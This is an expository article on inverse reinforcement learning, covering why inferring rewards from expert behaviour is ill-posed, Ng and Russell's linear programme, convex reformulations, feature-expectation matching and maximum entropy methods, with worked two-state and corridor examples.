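# Inverse reinforcement learning and the optimisation problems of numerical rewards

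## What inverse reinforcement learning asks

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from recordings of an expert at work, such as a driver joining a motorway or a pilot flying a remote-controlled helicopter. It represents those goals as a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and looks for the function that the expert seems to be maximising. This is difficult because very different numbers can produce the same behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) calls the search for the best-fitting reward "essentially ill-posed" and lists this ambiguity first among the field's challenges.

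### The forward problem and the inverse one

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a model of a task, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability. An agent that follows a policy collects a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return of that stream is

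r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a state under a policy, written V, is the average discounted return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. The forward problem is to find an optimal policy for a given reward.

A reward function is difficult to write down. Arora and Doshi consider a car on a busy motorway while another car tries to merge in front of or behind it. A designer might give +1 to an action that narrows the difference in speed between the two cars near the merging point and −1 to an action that widens it. But a good merge also depends on the gaps to the cars ahead and behind, and each gap needs its own number, in sensible proportion to the others. Designers often find such numbers by trial and error.

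The inverse problem keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but replaces the reward with an expert's behaviour. This behaviour is sometimes a complete policy, but more often it is a set of expert traces, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions (also called trajectories or demonstrations). For example, there are recordings of cars on slip roads, but nobody has a list of what a driver would do in every traffic situation. The task is to find a reward function under which the behaviour is optimal or close to it. The classical form of the problem makes the strong assumptions that the expert behaves optimally and that the learner knows how the environment responds to each action.

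### Where the question came from

Control engineers were the first to ask the question behind inverse reinforcement learning. Kalaba and Bellman (1963) posed a version in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, and a year later Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, gave the statement that later writers cite. A control law is a formula that turns measurements of a system into a control signal, and a performance index is the quantity that an optimal law minimises. Kalman's problem was to find all performance indices for which a given control law is optimal, since he did not expect a single answer. He solved it completely for a narrow class of problems, with linear dynamics, quadratic losses and a single control variable.

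Economists had a related interest. Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) cites Sargent's 1978 estimates of firms' demand for labour and an article by Rust on whether people behave according to Bellman's principle of optimality. Russell's paper brought the question into machine learning: given measurements of an agent's behaviour and sensory inputs, and a model of its surroundings, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal and proposed picking one of them with a linear programme.

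The terminology is still inconsistent. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) treats "inverse optimal control" as another name for IRL. Arora and Doshi reserve the term for methods that learn the expert's mapping from states to actions, which is hard to reconcile with Kalman's statement of the problem.

### Two states and two actions

A very small task can show most of what goes wrong. It has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always work. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent receives a reward of x for each step in A and y for each step in B. The expert moves from A to B and then stays there forever.

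Starting in B, the expert collects y + 0.9y + 0.81y + …, which sums to y/(1 − 0.9), so V(B) = 10y. Starting in A, it collects x once and then the value of B, discounted by 0.9 because it arrives one step later, so V(A) = x + 0.9 × 10y = x + 9y.

The expert's behaviour is optimal exactly when y ≥ x. An agent in A that stays one extra step before moving gets x + 0.9(x + 9y) = 1.9x + 8.1y, so moving at once is at least as good when x + 9y ≥ 1.9x + 8.1y, or y ≥ x. An agent in B that makes one trip to A and back gets y + 0.9(x + 9y) = 0.9x + 9.1y, so staying is at least as good when 10y ≥ 0.9x + 9.1y, which also gives y ≥ x. These two checks are enough because a policy in an MDP is optimal if no single deviation can improve it. An observer can therefore learn only that y ≥ x from the expert's behaviour.

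Four rewards that pass the test:

| Reward (x, y) | V(A) for the expert | V(B) for the expert | Value of staying in A for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 1000) | 9,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| (−5, −4) | −41 | −40 | −50 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With (0, 1), B is mildly pleasant, and with (0, 1000) it is a thousand times as pleasant. With (−5, −4), both places are bad, but B is less bad. With (0, 0), going to B is as good as going anywhere else. Recording the expert for longer would not distinguish between these rewards.

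### Copying the expert, or learning what it wants

Whether this ambiguity is harmful depends on what the reward is for. Ng and Russell named two purposes at the outset: apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of the second.

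Behaviour cloning is an alternative to apprenticeship that doesn't use rewards. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, it trains a policy directly to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. This is simple and often works, but small errors lead the machine into states that the expert seldom or never visited, where the policy has little data to draw on and makes larger errors. A reward function offers a way round this because it specifies a goal, which a planner can use to work out what to do in an unfamiliar state. In Arora and Doshi's showcase example, researchers used recordings of a helicopter pilot to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, then used the resulting reward to train a helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

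For this purpose the inferred reward can be wrong. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) says that its algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but that the policy it produces will still perform close to the expert as measured by that unknown reward. In the two-state task, a robot trained on (−5, −4) goes to B and stays there, as the expert does, even if the true reward is (0, 1). The exception among the four rewards is (0, 0), which gives a planner no reason to prefer any action. A planner that breaks the tie by staying in A would earn 0 under the true reward, while the expert earns 9.

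Anybody who wants to know the expert's goals is in a worse position, because rewards that produce identical behaviour in the old task can produce different behaviour once a new option is added. Suppose an engineer adds a third state, C (an off switch, say), which the robot can enter from A or B but cannot leave, and where it receives 0 for ever. For a robot in A with the reward (0, 1), going to B is worth 9 and going to C is worth 0, so it goes to B as before. With (−5, −4), the values are −41 and −5, so it switches itself off at once. If C instead gives 10 a step, going there from A is worth 90 to a robot with either (0, 1) or (0, 1000). The first robot now goes to C, while the second still goes to B, which is worth 9,000 to it.

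The standard argument for inferring rewards, which Russell made, is that a reward function transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, since a slight change in the environment can make a policy useless while the goal stays the same. This is true of the expert's actual reward, but a reward that merely fits the traces is not guaranteed to transfer, so the McGill slides are right to list the transferability of rewards as a presupposition.

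The two purposes also need different measures of success. Arora and Doshi point out that the distance between the inferred and true rewards is misleading, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the optimal policy. The rewards (0, 1) and (0, 1000) are 999 apart but lead to the same behaviour, while (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) are about 0.014 apart but lead to opposite behaviour. They prefer the inverse learning error, which is the gap between the value of the expert's policy and the value of the learned policy, both computed with the true reward. This is a good measure of apprenticeship, but (−5, −4) has an error of zero in the original task, so the error does not show whether a method has found what the expert wants.

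### Three ways to be ill-posed

IRL can fail each of the usual conditions for a well-posed problem, which go back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard in the early twentieth century. A solution must exist, be unique, and change only slightly when the data change slightly.

Some reward always fits the expert if (0, 0) is allowed, since it makes every policy optimal. A useful method must rule that answer out, and then a fitting reward may not exist. Take a different expert, one that stays in whichever state it starts in. Staying in A requires x ≥ y and staying in B requires y ≥ x, so x = y, and then moving is just as good as staying. No pair of numbers on the two states makes this expert's choices better than the alternatives. A richer reward, which gives 1 for the action of staying and 0 for moving, does. Richer rewards do not always help, though. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved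 that some tasks cannot be captured by any Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the present step and not on the history. For instance, suppose "always stay" and "always move" are the only acceptable policies in the two-state task. If both are optimal from either state, then staying and moving tie in A and also tie in B, so moving from A and staying in B is optimal too, even though it is not an acceptable policy.

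The problem can also have no solution when a method looks for the best reward by some standard instead of accepting any reward that fits. If the standard is the widest gap between y and x, then (0, 1000) beats (0, 1), and a wider gap is always possible unless someone sets a limit.

Uniqueness fails outright, and this is usually what researchers mean by "ill-posed". *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024), for example, calls the problem ill-posed because each task is consistent with many cost functions. The common remedy is normalisation, which fixes some of the numbers by convention. In the method described in *Online inverse reinforcement learning for nonlinear systems* (2018), setting every weight to zero minimises the error but gives no information, and there are infinitely many other solutions. Holding one weight at a known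 value removes the freedom of scale. In the two-state task, fixing y = 1 removes (0, 0) and (0, 1000) but still leaves every x up to 1. It also excludes (−5, −4), because no positive multiple of −4 equals 1. Fixing y = 1 therefore assumes that B is a good place to be.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use a different normalisation, in which no reward is negative and all the rewards add up to one. In the two-state example, this limits the answers to the line from (0, 1) to (½, ½). It rules out the all-zero reward but still allows the constant reward (½, ½), which is equally uninformative. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver may return a degenerate reward of this kind, depending on its objective or its rule for breaking ties.

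*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) describes recent work that makes the problem well-posed by seeking the feasible reward set instead of a single reward. This set contains all the rewards under which the observed behaviour is optimal. There is exactly one such set, and it always contains at least (0, 0), so a solution exists and is unique more or less by definition.

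It does not solve the problem of stability. Suppose the recordings show the expert leaving A a thousand times, and the feasible set is every pair with y ≥ x. Then one more recording shows the expert staying in A for a step. An exactly optimal expert takes both actions in the same state only when they are equally good, which requires x = y. The extra recording therefore shrinks the feasible set from half of the plane to a line, and changes the conclusion from "B is at least as good as A" to "A and B are equally good". This instability comes largely from the behavioural model, the assumption about how an expert's reward produces its behaviour. Under a model that allows for mistakes, the extra recording would be weak evidence and would barely change the conclusion.

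### The usual loop

Most methods search for a reward iteratively. They guess a reward, solve the forward problem for it, compare the resulting behaviour with the traces, and adjust the guess. Solving the forward problem is the inner loop, a complete planning or reinforcement learning task that the method must repeat in each iteration. This is trivial with two states, but in larger tasks it accounts for much of the computation. Arora and Doshi note that the resources IRL needs tend to grow disproportionately with the size of the problem.

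The comparison often uses feature expectations, the discounted amount of each described property that a policy collects on average. Suppose the two properties are "in A" and "in B". Starting from A, the expert collects 1 unit of A and 9 of B, while an agent that stays in A forever collects 10 of A and none of B. A simple rule adjusts each reward by adding one tenth of the agent's shortfall from the expert, or subtracting one tenth of its excess.

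If the first guess is (5, 0), the planner stays in A, which gives 9 units too much of A and 9 too little of B, so the guess becomes (4.1, 0.9). The planner stays in A with the same mismatch at this guess and at the next, (3.2, 1.8). The guess after that is (2.3, 2.7). Now y exceeds x, so the planner moves to B, the mismatch drops from 9 to 0, and the loop stops. If the first guess is (0, 0) and the planner breaks the tie by staying in A, one adjustment gives (−0.9, 0.9) and the loop stops there.

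Both runs reproduce the expert perfectly, but B comes out better than A by 0.4 in one and by 1.8 in the other. This difference is due entirely to the starting guess and the step size. A separate defect of the loop is that the mismatch stayed flat for three guesses and then vanished, so it did not show how close each guess was to the truth, and an optimiser that follows slopes would have none to follow.

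### Are the numbers to blame?

The claim to test is that numerical rewards cause these optimisation problems. It has some appeal because rewards can be scaled, shifted or made arbitrarily large without changing what the expert does, yet an optimiser has to stop at particular values. It is also not obvious that goals should be numbers. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count the reward hypothesis, the idea that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a reward signal, among three dogmas that have shaped modern reinforcement learning and that they think researchers should make explicit.

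The difficulty could also come from two other sources. One is the inverse problem itself, because behaviour is weak evidence about goals, however the goals are represented. The other is the algorithm, including its starting guess, step size, tie-breaking and inner loop. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* separates some of these sources by listing three practical challenges, which are the ambiguity of the task, the impossibility of computing with infinitely many variables and constraints, and the shortage of data about the expert and its environment.

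One way to tell which problems come from numerical rewards is to remove the numbers and see which problems remain. Replacing x and y in the two-state task with a ranking leaves three possibilities: A above B, B above A, or the two level. The expert's behaviour rules out only the first. The infinite family of scales and offsets disappears, and so does the disagreement between the two runs of the loop, since both put B above A. Those problems came from the numbers, but two others remain without them. The level ranking still fits, as (0, 0) did, because an expert that does not care might do anything, including what this one did. The single slip also still leaves "level" as the only ranking that fits.

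The ranking can show that B is better than A, but not whether B is worth a detour through somewhere worse than either. Drivers and pilots make that sort of trade-off all the time.

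## Choosing one reward by linear programming: the gridworld of 2000

Because a ranking cannot express trade-offs, most methods keep the numbers and add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. In an early example, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell choose the reward by solving a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Solvers find the best answer quickly from any starting point, so any remaining problems must come from the numbers, the inverse problem or the rule itself rather than the solver.

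### Which rewards fit

If a task has n states and the reward depends only on the state, a reward R is a list of n numbers. P* is the n × n matrix whose row for each state gives the probabilities of the next state when the expert acts. P_a is the corresponding matrix for an agent that takes some other action a.

The expert receives the reward of its present state and then the discounted value of wherever it lands, so V = R + γP*V. Collecting the terms in V gives (I − γP*)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

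V = (I − γP*)^(-1) R

The inverse exists whenever γ is less than 1. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, its action leads to next states that are worth at least as much on average as those any other action leads to:

P*V ≥ P_aV for every other action a

The present reward drops out because the agent gets it whatever it does. Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

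(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a

*Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the field, stresses that this is an "if and only if" condition, so the policy is optimal for exactly the rewards that satisfy it. An observer who knows the transition probabilities and the whole policy can compute every term in it except R. With k actions, the condition is a set of n(k − 1) linear inequalities.

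In the two-state task, the expert moves to B from either state, so both rows of P* are (0, 1). The other action leads to A from either state, so both rows of P_a are (1, 0). The inverse matrix has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10), which give the values from the previous section, V(A) = x + 9y and V(B) = 10y. Both inequalities then become 10y − (x + 9y) ≥ 0, which simplifies to y ≥ x.

A constant reward, including zero, always satisfies the inequalities. If every state gives reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so every action leads to the same expected value. Both sides of each inequality are therefore equal, and every policy is optimal.

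### Margin, sparsity and a bound

To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell asked for two further properties. The reward should make the expert's action much better than the second-best action, and it should be simple, in the sense of being zero in most states. Their programme looks for the R that maximises

Σ_s min_a [(P* − P_a)(I − γP*)^(-1) R]_s − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to a limit R_max on the size of each reward. The first sum is the margin. For each state it takes the gap between the expert's action and its closest rival, and adds up the gaps. The second sum is a regulariser, a term that makes some fitting rewards score better than others, and λ sets its weight. Without the limit, the margin could grow for ever. The minimum and the absolute values are not linear as they stand, but a few extra variables turn the whole thing into a linear programme.

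With rewards between −1 and 1, the two-state task has a gap of y − x in each state, and the objective is

2(y − x) − λ(|x| + |y|)

When x is negative or zero and y is positive or zero, |x| + |y| equals y − x, and the objective simplifies to (2 − λ)(y − x). The best answer is (−1, 1), as far apart as the bound allows, for any λ below 2, and (0, 0), the useless reward the method was meant to exclude, for any λ above 2. When λ is exactly 2, all pairs with x from −1 to 0 and y from 0 to 1 tie.

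The answer (−1, 1) gives A a negative reward because of the bound, not because of anything in the expert's behaviour. If the designer allows only rewards between 0 and 1, the same programme returns (0, 1) for every λ below 2, and A becomes neutral. The two answers can lead to different behaviour in a changed task. Suppose someone blocks the way to B and opens a way to a third state, which has a reward of −0.5 a step and no exit. With (−1, 1), staying in A is worth −10 and leaving is worth −1 − 4.5 = −5.5, so the robot leaves. With (0, 1), staying is worth 0 and leaving is worth −4.5, so it stays.

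In the two-state task, λ works as an on-off switch. A corridor of three states shows its more usual effect. The actions are left and right, an agent that walks into an end wall stays where it is, the discount factor is again 0.9, and the expert always goes right. The condition gives gaps of −R₁ + 0.1R₂ + 0.9R₃ in state 1, −R₁ − 0.9R₂ + 1.9R₃ in state 2 and −R₂ + R₃ in state 3. They add up to 3.8R₃ − 2R₁ − 1.8R₂. Each unit of reward in a state, of either sign, subtracts λ from the objective, so a nonzero reward can raise the objective only where the state's coefficient in this sum is larger than λ in absolute value.

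| λ | Rewards of states 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| Below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| Between 1.8 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| Between 2 and 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) |

All four rewards fit the expert's behaviour. Most people would write down the third to express "go to the right-hand end", but the programme finds it only if someone picks λ from the right range.

### The experiments of 2000

Ng and Russell tried their methods on three small problems. The programmer Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes the set-ups and re-implemented them.

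The first experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left corner and heads for the upper-right, where the task ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. The programme receives the complete policy and the transition probabilities. Shaz-5's version recovered a reward close to the true one. According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell's recovered rewards became simpler as they raised λ, as in the corridor. But only the goal square has a reward in this grid, and the sparsity term favours rewards of that kind. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the designer's idea of a simple reward is correct, but it is a weaker test of what happens when that idea is wrong.

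The second problem, the mountain car, has infinitely many states because position and velocity vary continuously, so the reward can no longer be a list with one value per state. Ng and Russell instead used a weighted sum of features, here 26 bell-shaped functions of the car's position, and solved for the weights. The programme includes the inequalities only for a sample of states. Since there may be no weights that satisfy them all, it allows violations but counts them double, as Martin explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the top of the hill, and Shaz-5 reports that the recovered function captured the structure of this reward.

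The third is a continuous version of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the chosen direction, plus some noise. The true reward is 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. This time the observer has only sampled traces and does not know what the expert would do in other states. The algorithm starts with a random policy and estimates the values of that policy and the expert's by averaging over many trials. A linear programme then finds the feature weights that maximise the difference between the expert's value and the random policy's. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, the algorithm adds it to the set of policies compared with the expert's, and the process repeats. Shaz-5 calls the solutions "reasonable".

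If the algorithm's first policy is to stay in A, the two-state task takes one round. The expert's trace from A is worth x + 9y and the rival's is worth 10x, so the gap is 9(y − x). With rewards between −1 and 1, the programme returns (−1, 1), and the best policy for that reward is the expert's. But one of the four possible deterministic policies is the expert's, and if the algorithm starts with that one, the gap is zero for every reward, so all rewards solve the programme equally well.

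The version for traces therefore needs the inner loop again, and it again depends on the first guess. The first version avoids the inner loop because its condition already contains a formula for the expert's value.

### When the transition probabilities are estimates

Even with a complete policy, an observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies how much this matters. It treats each inequality as a vector in n-dimensional space. A reward vector fits if its angle with each of these vectors is at most 90 degrees.

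They divide all finite problems into three regimes. In the first, only the zero reward makes the expert optimal. Taken literally, this regime is empty, because constant rewards make any expert optimal, but the classification still works if one sets constant rewards aside. In the two-state task, an expert that stays wherever it starts then falls into the first regime, because its arrows, (10, −10) and (−10, 10), point in opposite directions and only rewards with x = y make it optimal. The original expert, which goes to B and stays there, has (−1, 1) for both arrows, so it is in the regime where some reward makes its action strictly better than every alternative.

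In the boundary regime between these two, other rewards fit but always leave at least one tie. Whatever the algorithm, the slightest error in the estimated probabilities can move such a problem into either neighbouring regime, and Komanduru and Honorio conclude that solving it would take infinitely many samples.

For problems away from the boundary, they propose a different programme, which minimises the sum of absolute rewards while requiring every gap to be at least 1. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, and the programme needs neither λ nor the bound. They prove that the data needed to keep the expert optimal under the true probabilities grows no faster than n² log(nk)/β², where β measures how clearly a reward of fixed total size can separate the expert's actions from the alternatives.

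Komanduru and Honorio compared the two programmes on thirty random tasks with five states and five actions, and on thirty with seven of each. They gave both programmes the same estimated probabilities, then checked whether the expert's policy was optimal under the true ones. Their own programme succeeded almost every time once it had about as much data as the theory requires. The programme of 2000 succeeded far less often. A likely reason is that it adds up the gaps and requires only that none be negative, so it can leave a gap of zero in one state to get a large one elsewhere, and a small error then makes the zero gap negative. The comparison favours the newer programme, since every task was of the kind it was designed for. The discount factor was also only 0.1, so a reward two steps away counted for 1% of its value.

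Requiring a gap of 1 does not make the answer unique either. In the two-state task, the smallest possible sum of absolute rewards is 1, and (−1, 0), (−½, ½) and (0, 1) all achieve it.

### The case for convexity

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, returned to the programme of 2000 because, they say, most later formulations are nonconvex. When no small step improves the answer to a convex problem, that answer is the best there is, but in a nonconvex problem it may be only a local optimum, better than its neighbours but worse than some answer further away. Researchers then have to settle for approximate solutions, often after many iterations and with no guarantee that the method will converge. Zhu and colleagues are particularly concerned about psychology and neuroscience, where scientists infer an animal's reward function and base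 further analyses and experiments on it, all of which are in doubt if another laboratory cannot reproduce the reward.

Their description of the field is too sweeping. They count maximum entropy methods as nonconvex, but the original version, which matches the expert's feature expectations, is convex when transitions are deterministic and the reward is a weighted sum of features. Qiao and Beling also use a convex formulation for the finite problem, a quadratic programme that finds the most probable reward under a Bayesian model. For continuous spaces, *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* gives a convex programme that penalises violations of the optimality conditions and limits the size of the solution, which guarantees that an optimum exists.

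What Zhu and colleagues add is a practical version of the old programme, in about thirty lines of code for a free Python package, and an analysis of λ. They show that the zero reward is optimal whenever λ reaches a critical value,

λ_max = inf ‖z‖_∞ over all z in ∂J(0)

Here J is the margin with its sign reversed, ∂J(0) is the set of slopes of J at the zero reward (there can be several if J has a kink there), and ‖z‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries of z. In the two-state task, J = 2x − 2y has the single slope (2, −2), so the critical value is 2, matching the direct calculation. In the corridor, the critical value is 3.8.

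They recommend a λ just below the point at which the reward becomes zero, to get the simplest reward that still contains information, and they find it by bisection. In the two-state task, starting from the interval 0 to 10, bisection would test 5 and 2.5, which both give zero, then 1.25, which gives a useful reward, and so converge on 2. This automates the choice of λ, but the choice still rests on the belief that the simplest reward is the right one.

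Zhu and colleagues' main test is a 16 × 16 grid with five actions (the four directions and staying put) and a 10% chance of a random move. With λ = 2 and a bound of 100, the programme took 1.65 seconds. They believe this is much faster than existing methods, which they say generally need minutes at this scale, but they did not time any other method on the same grid. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, and its optimal policy agreed with the expert's in 94% of the states.

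Neither figure is easy to interpret. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 for a random guess. Scale doesn't affect it, which is sensible here, but adding a constant to every reward does. If the true reward in the two-state task is (0, 1), the answer (−1, 1) scores 0.71 and (−5, −4) scores −0.62, although all three produce the same behaviour. As for the 94%, the constraints already make the expert's policy optimal under any reward that the programme returns, so the other 6% should be ties or rounding errors. Even a perfect match would be little evidence that the reward is correct.

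### An expert that changes its mind

The programme assumes that one reward explains everything the expert does. Suppose the expert in the two-state task goes to B, rests there, and then returns to A to rest. As with the expert that stays wherever it starts, only constant rewards fit. Every constant reward has a margin of zero, so the penalty selects (0, 0) for any positive λ. Zhu and colleagues warn of this collapse when an expert pursues conflicting subgoals, as animals often do in behavioural experiments.

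They fix this by cutting the trace into segments, one for each subgoal, and solving for a separate reward in each. The inequalities apply only to the states that the expert visited in that segment. If an action would lead out of those states, the method treats it as running into a wall. In the example, the trip to B gives (−1, 1) and the trip back gives (1, −1).

Zhu and colleagues tested this on a "greedy snake" that chases a reward around a 48 × 48 grid. Each time the snake reaches the reward, a new one appears on a random square. Over 2,022 actions and 48 changes of reward, the square with the highest estimated reward was always the true one, 94% of the predicted actions matched, and the calculations took 432 milliseconds in total. But they gave the method the times at which the reward moved. Since each segment ends when the snake reaches its target, guessing the last square of each segment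 would probably have located the rewards just as well. In real data someone has to find the change points first, and if the segments they choose are short enough, any behaviour is optimal for some sequence of rewards.

Another repair keeps a single reward and lets the expert make mistakes. The formulation in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a slack variable to the inequality for each state and action, so a reward may violate the inequality but incurs a penalty. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar change for linear control systems, the kind that Kalman studied. Requiring the reward to reproduce the expert's control law exactly may leave no solution when the estimate of that law is inaccurate, so the method minimises the mismatch instead. The lack of a solution would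 at least alert the user to a problem. The programme of 2000 always has a solution, because a reward of zero satisfies its constraints, and a user could mistake that zero for evidence that the expert is indifferent.

### What a convex programme leaves open

Because the linear programme is convex, it has no local optima worse than the global one, so the starting guess does not affect the quality of the answer. The simple loop in the previous section put B ahead of A by 0.4 or by 1.8, depending on where it began. With λ = 1 and a bound of 1, the linear programme returns (−1, 1) from any starting point. Two laboratories that use the same settings will get the same reward unless there is a tie, as at λ = 2, where different solvers can return different answers.

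They still have to agree on the settings. In the corridor, maximising the sum of the gaps with λ = 0 gives the reward (−1, −1, 1). Maximising the smallest gap with the same bound gives (−1, −0.82, 1), and Komanduru and Honorio's programme gives (−0.1, 0, 1). All three programmes are convex, and each has a single optimal reward. If someone blocks the way to state 3, a robot with the first reward has no preference between states 1 and 2, while a robot with either of the others goes to state 2.

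The bound and λ are needed only because rewards are numbers, since a ranking has no size to limit or penalise. Using a ranking would not rule out the constant reward, as the previous section showed. It also would not prevent the collapse when an expert goes back and forth, because no fixed ranking can put B strictly above A on one trip and strictly below it on the next.

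## Matching the routes of taxi drivers: maximum entropy

The linear programme of 2000 assumes that the expert always takes the best available action. Taxi drivers miss turnings, and two experienced drivers often take different routes between the same two places, so the only rewards that fit all their traces may be constant ones. Many methods for such data build on Abbeel and Ng, who looked for behaviour that would earn as much as the expert's under the expert's reward, without insisting on finding that reward.

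### Imitation without the true reward

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w·φ(s)

For a driver, one feature might be 1 when the car has just hit something and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 in the middle lane. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Only the weights are unknown. Since they are the same at every step, they come out of the sum that defines the value of a policy π:

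E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

Here μ(π) is the list of the policy's feature expectations. Now suppose that a learner finds a policy whose list lies within a distance ε of the expert's. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the length of w is at most 1. The argument works for every permitted w, including the expert's, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations earns as much reward as the expert without having to find w. If the true reward also depends on something outside the list of features, the loss grows in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss.

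To find such a policy, Abbeel and Ng alternate between choosing weights and planning, much as in the method of 2000 for sampled traces. They prove that the loop stops after a limited number of rounds, and that

2k log(2k/δ) / (ε(1 − γ))²

traces are enough for it to succeed with probability 1 − δ. With 22 features, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 on values that can reach 10, and 95% confidence, this comes to about 30,000 traces. That is a worst-case guarantee, and a learner may need far fewer.

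### What the feature expectations leave open

Often no single policy in the loop matches the expert, but a mixture of them does. The learner then picks one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

In the two-state task, suppose the expert stays in A for ever in half of its runs and moves to B at once in the other half. Starting from A, it collects an average of 5.5 units of "in A" and 4.5 of "in B". A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between these two behaviours matches these averages. So does a robot that moves from A with probability 1/11 at each step and then stays in B, because its discounted time in A is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 10/11) = 5.5. Both robots earn the same average reward under any x and y, but the second never settles in A.

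This is an instance of a general result that Syed, Bowling and Schapire prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008). Every mixture of policies has an equivalent policy that chooses actions using only the present state. To construct it, they average the discounted number of times that each policy takes each action in each state, then use each action's share of a state's total as its probability in that state. They used the result to write imitation as a single linear programme, which avoids the inner loop and ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments than their earlier iterative method. But the programme chooses among matching policies by the best worst-case improvement on the expert, not by evidence of how the expert behaves.

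Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) give a more absurd case in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, in which a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both figures by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and driving in circles on that trip until it reached the totals.

The weights are just as ambiguous as the policies, and all-zero weights still fit any expert.

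### The least committed distribution

The same group solved this in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) by choosing a probability for every possible trace. They considered the distributions whose average features equal the expert's and picked the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), where ζ is a trace. Entropy is highest when all traces are equally likely, so this distribution makes some traces more likely than others only as far as matching the features requires.

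Suppose there are three routes from an airport to a city centre, with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and the recorded trips average 7 miles. A model could match that average by putting 70% of trips on the last route and 30% on the first, or 40% on the last and 60% on the second. The maximum entropy answer also matches it but includes all three routes, with 15%, 29% and 55% of trips respectively.

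A short calculation gives the general form. To maximise the entropy subject to the constraints, one introduces a multiplier for each feature, collected in a list θ, and another, c, for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + c = 0

where f(ζ) is the trace's total of each feature. Solving for P(ζ),

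P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

and Z(θ), the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all traces, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers act as reward weights, because θ·f(ζ) is the total reward of the trace if each feature is worth its entry in θ. Traces with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward multiplies the probability by e. In the airport example, θ is 0.128 per mile, so every mile of motorway makes a route about 14% more likely.

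It remains to find θ. If f̃ is the average feature total of the recorded traces, their average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The slope of log Z(θ) is the model's own average feature total, so the gradient of L is

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If the model predicts too few miles of motorway, the weight on motorways goes up. The planner in the first section's simple loop always took the best action, but here the probabilities change smoothly with θ, so an optimiser can follow the gradient and reduce the mismatch gradually.

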